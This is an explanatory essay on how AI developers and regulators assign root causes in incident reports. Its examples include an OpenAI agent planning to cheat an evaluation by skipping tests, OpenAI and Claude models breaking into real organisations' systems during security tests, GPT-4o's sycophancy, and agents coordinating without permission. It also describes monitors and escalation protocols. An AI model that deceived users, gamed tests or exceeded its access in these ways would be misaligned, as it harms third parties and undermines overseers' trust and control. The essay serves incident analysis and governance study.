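# Root causes in AI developers' incident reports: single decisions and failures between teams

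## What is a safety incident at an AI developer, and what is a root cause?

An AI incident report is an account written by a developer, a regulator or an outside investigator after an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. The writer records what happened and tries to explain why, mostly to help prevent another incident. Investigators often sum up the explanation as a "root cause", but people who study accidents disagree about whether an incident ever has only one. The disagreement matters in practice at companies that train and run large AI models, where separate teams may change the same product in the same week.

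An invented case shows the difficulty. A company runs a chat assistant that answers everyday health questions. Its memory team changes how the assistant handles long conversations, so that it works from a short summary of older messages instead of keeping them all in view. The team checks that the summaries keep the main points of the conversation, and approves the change. Meanwhile, users complain that the assistant nags because it asks about allergies every time before it names a medicine. The dialogue team changes it to ask only once, at the start. The team tests this on short conversations, where the assistant takes the answer into account every time, and approves the change. Both changes go out in the same update. Soon after, a user who mentioned an aspirin allergy in his first message asks, forty messages later, what to take for a headache. The summary has left out the allergy, and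 the assistant suggests aspirin without asking again. He takes it and ends up in hospital.

The trigger is the last event before the failure, here Tuesday's update. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but wasn't enough to cause it. Here the contributing factors are summaries that lose details, a question that is asked only once, and a release procedure under which each team tests its own change and nobody tests the two together. The root cause is the factor that investigators name as the basic reason for the incident. Investigators have to choose it because, unlike the trigger, it isn't recorded in a log.

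Undoing the trigger usually stops the harm, so it is tempting to call the trigger the root cause. If the company withdraws Tuesday's update, the next user with an allergy is safe, but the release procedure hasn't changed.

### Incidents, hazards and the events a developer handles

The definition of an AI incident that much later work borrows comes from the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, use the term for any event, circumstance or run of events in which the development or use of an AI system, or a malfunction in it, leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms (several systems may be involved):

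- injury or harm to the health of a person or a group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not, count as hazards. If an engineer had noticed the missing allergy on Wednesday and withdrawn the update, the company would have had a hazard rather than the incident it has by Thursday evening.

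The definition is broad. "Use" covers misuse, intentional or not, and purposes the developer did not intend. Harm can arise before deployment, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training on proprietary material. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational loss counts as harm to property. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses both definitions in a proposed international reporting format. The OECD also applies them in a public monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds events in news articles, so it will not include a near miss known only inside the company.

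Other bodies define incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that most of those written for policy require actual harm. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes near misses from its definition of a "serious incident", while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts them. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

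None of these definitions sorts events the way a developer's own staff would have to. The events they handle include outages and quality faults, where the service goes down or its answers get worse. In a security breach, an outsider gets into the company's systems or copies a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. In misuse, the model works as built, but a person uses it to do something harmful, such as writing fraudulent emails aimed at a particular victim. In a misalignment incident, the model acts against the intentions of its developer or user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code. A developer can also breach its own safety policy, for instance by releasing a model without an evaluation it had promised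 to run, and this may hurt nobody.

These kinds overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's server during a test has committed both a security breach and a misalignment incident, and no standard scheme determines how to classify it. The law does not follow these divisions either. California's SB 53 is a 2025 statute on the most capable models. According to the comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, its list of "critical safety incidents" covers tampering with or theft of weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception item requires no injury, but it does require a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to draw out.

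### Would it have happened without this?

The usual way to decide whether a factor caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

In the aspirin case, the allergy would have stayed in view without the summaries. If the repeated question had been kept, the user would have mentioned the allergy a second time. If both changes had been tested together on long conversations, someone would probably have spotted the fault before Tuesday. All of these factors pass, yet neither change would have done harm alone, because the old question would have made up for a poor summary, and a full record of the conversation for the missing question.

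The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats legal cases in which several factors are each necessary, and sufficient only together, as the ordinary kind. Courts commonly hold each contributor fully liable in such cases, so they don't have to choose one main cause. An investigator whose form has space for only one cause does have to choose.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) applies the test to a whole list of traits of workplace AI systems. The list consists of opposed pairs, such as thorough and simple or practical and imaginative. The coding instructions require checking, for each trait, whether the incident would still occur if the AI were not showing it, and they allow more than one trait to meet the test.

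Used alone, the test counts far too many things as causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of an assassinated president. His grandmother's giving birth to his mother was necessary for his death, but nobody would call it the cause. By the same reasoning, the user's headache caused his trip to hospital. Philosophers call the problem of separating causes from background conditions "selection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* leaves open whether the two differ at all. According to *Causation Outside the Law*, the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact, rooted in ordinary judgement, and that courts do not simply draw it to suit a policy.

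If Hart and Honoré are right, ordinary judgement rules out the grandmother and the headache, but it does not obviously settle whether the root cause is the summaries, the change to the question or the release procedure. One investigator might name the summaries, because a health assistant should never lose track of an allergy. Another might name the change to the question, because such a safeguard should not depend on memory. A third might name the release procedure, because fixing it could also catch the next harmful pair of changes. These are reasonable grounds, but they concern repair and responsibility more than what happened on Thursday. In that sense, naming one factor as the root cause is a choice, though not necessarily an arbitrary one.

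The test can also miss real causes. Suppose that, besides the summaries, the assistant had a second fault, a length limit that cut off the first message of any long conversation. Either fault alone would have lost the allergy, so removing only one would not have prevented the harm, and the test, applied strictly, counts neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, critics call the but-for test over-inclusive, under-inclusive or both.

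The missing joint test is also awkward because it is an omission. In Anglo-American law, a person who fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable, even if the harm depended on the failure, unless something such as an earlier undertaking created a duty to act. If the release manager had agreed to test the two changes together, her failure to do so would look like a cause. If the job belonged to no one, an investigator looking for the person at fault will find nobody and may leave the omission out of the account, even though it passes the but-for test just as the two changes do.

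### People, systems and holes in the defences

Safety researchers have argued about where to look for the causes of accidents since long before AI. Heinrich's domino model, proposed in the 1930s, describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, four of the five mainly place the cause with the person. More broadly, the review argues that an investigator's view of how accidents happen shapes the investigation procedure and therefore the findings.

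In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, the British psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining errors. In what he called the person approach, investigators look at the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and explain them by forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. They therefore recommend retraining, discipline or another written procedure. In the system approach, investigators expect people to make errors even in the best organisations. They treat an error as a consequence of earlier conditions in the organisation, and ask why the defences failed to stop it.

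Reason acknowledged that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, suits managers who want to keep the institution out of the matter, and was legally convenient, at least in Britain. He also granted that some unsafe acts are egregious, but he argued that most are not, citing a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. The same circumstances can provoke the same error in different people, so replacing the person who made it leaves those circumstances unchanged.

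His Swiss cheese model illustrates the system approach. An organisation's layers of defence, such as alarms, trained staff and procedures, are like slices of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no damage because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through them all.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system, and they usually have short-lived effects. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and they can lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another, and this was the immediate trigger of the explosion. Reason complained that followers of the person approach often look no further than such acts,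 although virtually all of them have earlier causes, including some higher up in the organisation.

The aspirin case fits the Swiss cheese model fairly well. The repeated question was a slice of cheese, which the dialogue team removed for a decent reason, and the release procedure was a latent condition. But no nurse or operator stood at the sharp end, because the assistant itself gave the user the bad advice. The metaphor is also somewhat strained, because each team's test worked as intended. The problem was a slice that had never existed, and an investigator who inspects the existing slices one at a time could overlook it.

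### Three places to put the cause

A single-decision cause is one identifiable choice or act by one person or team. A cross-team failure arises from how teams hand over work, share information or divide responsibility, and it can occur even if every team does its own task acceptably. These categories correspond only loosely to Reason's person and system approaches. For example, a director who cancels joint testing to save a week makes a single decision, but she also creates what Reason would call a latent condition. Reason wrote that such decisions may be mistaken but need not be.

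An investigator can also often redescribe a failure between teams as a single decision, or the reverse. In the aspirin incident, the investigator could write that nobody had the job of testing the two changes together, or that the release manager approved the update without a joint test. Both statements may be true, and both factors pass the counterfactual test, but the first suggests adding a step to the procedure, while the second suggests talking to the release manager.

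Explanations of AI incidents can also put the cause in a third place, the model's own behaviour or a technical fault. Explanations of this type, such as "the assistant gave unsafe advice" or "the summary dropped the allergy", mention no person or organisation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, sharply criticises explanations that end there. "The chatbot hallucinated" doesn't show whether the problem began with poisoned training data, a hostile prompt or a flawed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and each calls for a different precaution. The paper also calls on investigators to examine organisational decisions, including whether routines had normalised over-reliance on the technology, and gives that work the same weight as the technical analysis. Ezell and colleagues include the model's cognitive errors in their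 framework for agent incidents, but they too trace those errors to the system's design and the context in which it runs.

That does not make a technical finding an evasion, and reaching one is sometimes the hardest part of the inquiry. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the reason was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company's explanation was that several changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have made the model more flattering when combined. This explanation describes a technical interaction, much like the one between the summaries and the question, but leaves open whether anyone was responsible for testing the changes together.

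## How do AI developers classify incidents, and what do official forms ask?

OpenAI published its explanation of the GPT-4o update but not the form, if any, that its investigators filled in. Outsiders know little about such forms at any large AI developer. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI as of November 2025. It did not assess Microsoft.

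Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some information, partly because California now requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers how the company responds to safety incidents, among other topics. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines a response procedure and refers to a fuller internal document, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The outline has no severity scale or report template, and Anthropic's announcement mentions neither. OpenAI's procedure is still the easiest to follow from beginning to end.

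### From the alert to the review

OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from an automated monitor, an employee, a user's support ticket, a regulator or a journalist. If the aspirin case happened there, OpenAI would probably learn of it through a complaint, because the assistant's answer was an ordinary suggestion for a headache. A monitor could detect the problem only if it had information about the allergy.

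Agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, need faster detection because they can do damage before anyone complains. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The report describes monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

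Anthropic has automated more of this step. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, describes a classifier for the company's testing environments, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspect ones. When a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

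Anthropic acknowledged that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments (the practice tasks on which a model learns) as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning but has not said what they are.

Once staff take an alert seriously, they have to decide whether it counts as an incident and how severe it is. OpenAI's internal plan has procedures for both decisions. The public framework also has risk tiers, which run from Tier 1 to Tier 3, but these grade what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. They don't grade the severity of incidents, so a model in the lowest tier could still cause a severe one, for example by giving a patient fatal advice.

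The most specific claims about severity come from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. It reported a documented emergency plan with a threshold for triggering a response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported at least one full drill in the previous year. Its answers do not state the threshold.

Besides rating severity, staff need to choose a response track. OpenAI has a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for AI safety incidents. A stolen password clearly belongs under the first, but an agent's break-in during a test could fall under either. The choice probably determines which specialists see the evidence first, and it may also affect what they look for. A security engineer will want to know how the agent got in, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the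 goals their developers intend, will want to know why it broke in.

Developers describe containment more readily than other parts of the process, and the measures they describe don't require knowing the cause. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use, and that it had used the rollback for the flattering GPT-4o update. Z.ai claimed it could restore an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and briefly paused its internal tests too.

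OpenAI's framework has investigators determine "the root cause, scope, and impact of the incident", after which the company works on longer-term solutions to "root causes". The switch from singular to plural may just be loose drafting. Finding a root cause is a standard part of the investigation, but a retrospective, to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions, is held only "if needed". If the retrospective is where people from different teams compare what each of them knew, an investigator can name a root cause before that conversation, or without it. The public outline has no safeguard against this, though OpenAI's internal plan might.

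OpenAI similarly limited the Hugging Face report to technical lessons and said that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It also wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Publishing a technical account before an organisational one makes sense because other companies can patch their systems sooner, but it also means readers learn how the agents got out well before they learn why nobody stopped them.

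Developers publish a good deal about the last step, corrective action. OpenAI's plan ranges from stricter network isolation to changes in training. The company submitted it to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders from several functions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has independent oversight of safety and security. Anthropic listed its new monitors and a set of practices for outside testers, and it has resumed outside testing under those practices. Such lists show outsiders which weaknesses a company has decided to repair. They mostly leave out who is responsible for each repair and when it is due, which software engineers have long included in their incident reports.

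### The blameless postmortem

OpenAI describes its process with the software engineering terms "retrospective", "on-call" and "action item". These terms come from running large online services, where engineers write a postmortem after an outage. Google did much to spread this practice with its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which includes a chapter on postmortems and a worked example.

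In a blameless postmortem, the writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They describe what people did without accusing anyone, because engineers who expect punishment will keep quiet about their part in an outage, and the company then loses the details it needs to prevent another one. Google traced the idea to healthcare and aviation, so it shares many of its origins with Reason's system approach. It has limits, for instance when someone knowingly hides a danger, but most outages don't involve that.

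Google's example concerns an imaginary outage of a search service for Shakespeare's works. Its fields are:

- date, authors and status;
- a summary and the impact;
- root causes;
- the trigger;
- the resolution and how staff detected the problem;
- action items, each with a type, an owner and a tracking number;
- lessons learned, divided into what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky;
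- a timeline and supporting information.

This form is old but has several useful features. It separates the trigger from the root causes, and it uses the plural "root causes". The heading about luck also leads writers to include near misses, because they have to think about how the incident could have been worse.

Suppose an engineer fills in the form for the aspirin case. She enters Tuesday's update as the trigger. Under root causes, she writes that the summaries drop details and that the assistant asks about allergies only once. Under action items, she writes that the memory team will make sure every summary keeps allergies and that the dialogue team will restore the repeated question. Both actions are easy to assign because each concerns software that a team already maintains. A joint test of changes from different teams is harder to enter because no team is responsible for how those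 changes interact. A good engineer might still put it under "what went wrong". But no field prompts her to consider who was responsible for the combination, and with two sensible repairs already listed, the form looks complete.

It is unclear how closely AI developers follow this model. Google DeepMind belongs to the company that published it, but its staff may not use it for incidents involving a misaligned agent. OpenAI's public framework uses some of the same vocabulary but does not call the company's retrospectives blameless. The form can also be harder to complete for an AI incident than for an outage, because the cause is harder to find. Engineers can usually reproduce a server running out of memory and find the faulty line of code, but when a model does something strange, they may have to rerun it many times with small changes to its environment to find the cause. Anthropic is doing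 this for its July incidents, and it said at the end of August that it had not fully answered several of its questions.

### When behaviour fits no category

OpenAI's Hugging Face report contains an unusually direct admission about classification. The company wrote that the behaviour of agents can take new forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising such behaviour, it added, can take expertise from the alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour.)

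Suppose two agents in separate tests start leaving each other notes in a shared folder. A security analyst finds no outside attacker and no stolen account, because both agents have permission to write to the folder. A safety reviewer finds no harmful answer, because the tests involve no user. Each could correctly close the alert by the standards of their own category. An alignment researcher might be alarmed that the agents had begun to coordinate without permission, but she would see the alert only if someone sent it to her.

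OpenAI's remedy is a four-part protocol for misalignment incidents, which it is adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The report introduces the protocol under "Changes made" but describes it almost entirely in the future tense, so the protocol was largely a plan as of August 2026.

OpenAI is drawing up a framework to define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The first example includes an agent that tries to escape and fails, a near miss that nobody would have to report under a rule that required harm.

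Warnings from automated monitors and employees are to go through an established **escalation path**, where someone sorts them and passes them to the right people. This builds on the paging system described above. In the invented example, the security analyst would have somewhere to send an alert that was not a security breach but still looked odd.

OpenAI intends to specify more exactly which teams must take part in the response, including the relevant security and safety staff. The alignment researcher would then not have to rely on a colleague to remember to call her.

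The protocol is also meant to clarify who makes consequential decisions, such as whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

A company needs to define both ownership and decision rights. If it only lists the teams that must attend a meeting, five teams may have a say while none feels entitled to stop an expensive training run. If it only names a decision-maker, that person may decide without hearing from the one team that understands the behaviour. OpenAI plans to do both, which suggests that it sees coordination between teams as part of the problem, along with the agents' conduct.

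However, a list of triggers describes behaviour that someone has already thought of, whereas OpenAI's complaint was about new forms of behaviour. The list is not the only safeguard, since the company also plans audits to look for unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and employees can raise concerns that match no trigger. A second limitation is that the protocol covers how to respond to an incident rather than how to explain it. It should make it clearer who may stop a dangerous run, but the published description mentions no requirement for investigators to record afterwards how responsibility was divided before the run began.

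### What the law makes a developer write down

Internal forms may be secret, but the forms that governments require are not. The most demanding of them comes from the European Union. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will do this. They must supply at least the following, to the best of their knowledge:

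1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and the people affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis;
9. any patterns from monitoring after release that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

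The deadline depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers have not published severity scales, so this is one of the few public rankings of AI incidents by urgency. The deadlines don't strictly follow severity, since a company has longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model.

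Only the first seven items are due by then. The root cause analysis and the patterns can follow in later reports, which the company must send at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. A company may therefore choose its remedy up to two months before it must give the AI Office a complete explanation. This delay is sensible if the company would otherwise have to guess the cause after two days. But the remedy can then shape the explanation, because an investigator who knows what the company has already fixed will be tempted to call that the root cause.

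Ezell and colleagues, writing about an earlier draft of the Code, complained that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to use. The final version still prescribes no method, but it requires the company to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of its safeguards.

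This wording makes the model's output the starting point. In the aspirin case, the output is the suggestion to take aspirin, the input is a long conversation with a summary in place of its first message, and the failed safeguard is the allergy question. An investigator could complete every part of item 8 with these facts, which are correct and useful. She could also add that the release procedure had no joint test, because this contributed to the output and "factors" is a broad word. The same information could go in the chain of events in item 3. So the Code allows an organisational explanation but does not require one.

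In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template. Its fields follow the information that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

A separate duty applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that Article 73 of the AI Act requires their providers to notify national market surveillance authorities rather than the AI Office. Providers generally have fifteen days to report, but ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, they must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must inform the authorities before altering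 the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence about the causes, but the article does not mention a root cause analysis. The Commission's draft template of September 2025 has five sections, of which OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists administrative information and data about the system first.

American state laws ask for much less. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to a summary by Anthropic, which endorsed the bill. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit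 of 72 hours instead of 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 asked for the same details, except whether the incident was connected with internal use.

The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary format with 29 criteria, intended to make reports from different countries comparable. It has no deadline of its own. The criteria include the harm, the people affected, the AI system and the task it was performing.

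| Instrument | Deadline | Root cause required? | Any field on organisation, handovers or responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days for the initial report; final report within 60 days of resolution | Yes, by the final report | None specifically; the chain of events and contributing factors leave room |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | Not by name; the provider must investigate | None in the article |
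| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | None; voluntary | No root cause analysis | No question about handovers between a developer's teams |

The gaps in the last two columns are easier to defend for some instruments than for others. A report due in 72 hours is meant to raise an alert, and a developer who had to name a cause that early would often name the wrong one. The OECD designed its framework for comparing incidents across countries, and details of handoffs inside one company would rarely help with that. The gaps are harder to defend in the EU's final report, because the developer may have had months to investigate and the AI Office expects an explanation. A company could leave its own organisation out of that explanation and still complete every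 field.

The omission is curious because the same Code sets detailed organisational requirements elsewhere. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The owners also manage the response to serious incidents. Under the standard that the Code presumes sufficient, a larger company gives the support and monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. An official at the AI Office could compare these responsibilities with the account of an incident to find where the two diverged, but the reporting measures do not require the developer to make that comparison.

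Developers also have a reason not to volunteer failures between teams. A technical fault can sound like bad luck, whereas "nobody had the job of testing these changes together" sounds like an admission. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Until it is, companies' lawyers will probably prefer the narrower explanation whenever the form allows it.

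## Which causes have developers named in their published reports?

AI developers have published most of their incident accounts voluntarily, so no official form limited the causes they could name. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several, ranging from a few lines on social media to a long technical study.

### One employee's edit

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to users in public on the social network X. Grok's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, which staff can edit without retraining the model. In February 2025 users who asked Grok to show its prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, explained on X that an employee had added the line because they thought it would help. He added that this person had come from OpenAI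 and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line.

Babuschkin attributed the incident to one act by one person and remarked on that person's background. His explanation is close to what Reason called the person approach, and it leaves out how a newcomer's edit could reach the public without a colleague stopping it.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 am on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had bypassed the existing review of prompt edits. xAI did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

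After the May edit, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI had blamed an individual, but all three remedies were changes to its system, which suggests that its engineers saw more than one cause. It is unclear whether a proper investigation of the February edit would have prevented the May one. xAI may have introduced its review of prompt edits because of the February incident, and a determined insider can get around a decent control.

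In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and said the root cause was an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, stressing that the underlying language model was not at fault. For 16 hours, the update had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so the bot echoed extremist users. xAI deleted the old code. Its explanation doesn't mention any employee, although somebody wrote the update and somebody presumably approved it. Wrong instructions had reached Grok in all three cases, but xAI blamed a person in the other two and software in this one. The causes may really have differed, since the May edit was apparently deliberate and the July one apparently wasn't, but xAI has not published enough for outsiders to check.

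### Changes that went wrong in combination

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. In its first post about the update, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

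In the longer post, OpenAI explains that it scores a model's answers with several reward signals during post-training, and the model learns to produce answers that score well overall. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the flattery worse for some users, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

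OpenAI also described how it decided to release the update. The automated tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results, but some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

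OpenAI named both a technical interaction and a single decision. Unlike the two teams in the aspirin example, it had tested its changes together, but the test missed the problem because nobody had designed it to look for flattery. An investigator who then recommended joint testing would be recommending something the company already did.

OpenAI's account is also compatible with a failure between teams, but the company did not offer that explanation or identify which teams had made the separate changes. The testers' doubts reached the people deciding on the launch, but the testers had no power to stop the release. OpenAI's remedies concentrate on that lack of power. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add measurements of sycophancy.

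Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, is the most conventional of these reports and reads much like an ordinary software postmortem. In August and early September, users had complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic found three bugs that overlapped in time:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of them. A routine change to the way the company spread its traffic, on 29 August, pushed the share to 16% in the worst hour.
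- A misconfiguration on 25 August made some servers insert stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer.
- Also in late August, new code exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the software that translates engineers' code for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a symptom of the third bug. The following August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but they had fixed a different fault, and the workaround had been hiding a deeper one.

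The overlap made the bugs hard to find because users on different platforms saw different symptoms at different rates. Anthropic's quality tests were too noisy to detect the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. This could be a failure between teams, if the people reading complaints didn't know what the people running the servers had changed. It could equally be one overworked team with a long list of recent changes. Anthropic's remedies were more sensitive tests, continuous tests on the live service and better debugging tools, which would help in either case.

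### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic has explained its incidents of 2026 at much greater length, and its explanation changed between July and September. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards the model needs. In one kind of test, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises involved in the incidents.

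Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look for the text. Irregular's environment was actually connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said that neither company had known about the misconfiguration.

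Three models then gained access to real organisations' systems. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and took several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

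The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, and had found all three by the next day. By then, evidence of the earliest incident had been in the records for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic listed several precautions that might have caught the problem: checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time, and reading more of the transcripts or network records afterwards. Either company could have done this last check. In August Anthropic added that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its recent work on monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those run with third parties.

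This is the clearest account of a cross-team failure in any of the reports, although the teams belonged to different companies. One company wrote the prompt, the other built the environment, and the two did not match. The account doesn't establish who had agreed to check that the environment was sealed. Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture, it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is generous to its partner and probably good for the working relationship, but it also lets Anthropic leave out how the two companies had divided the work, which another developer would need to know to avoid the same misunderstanding.

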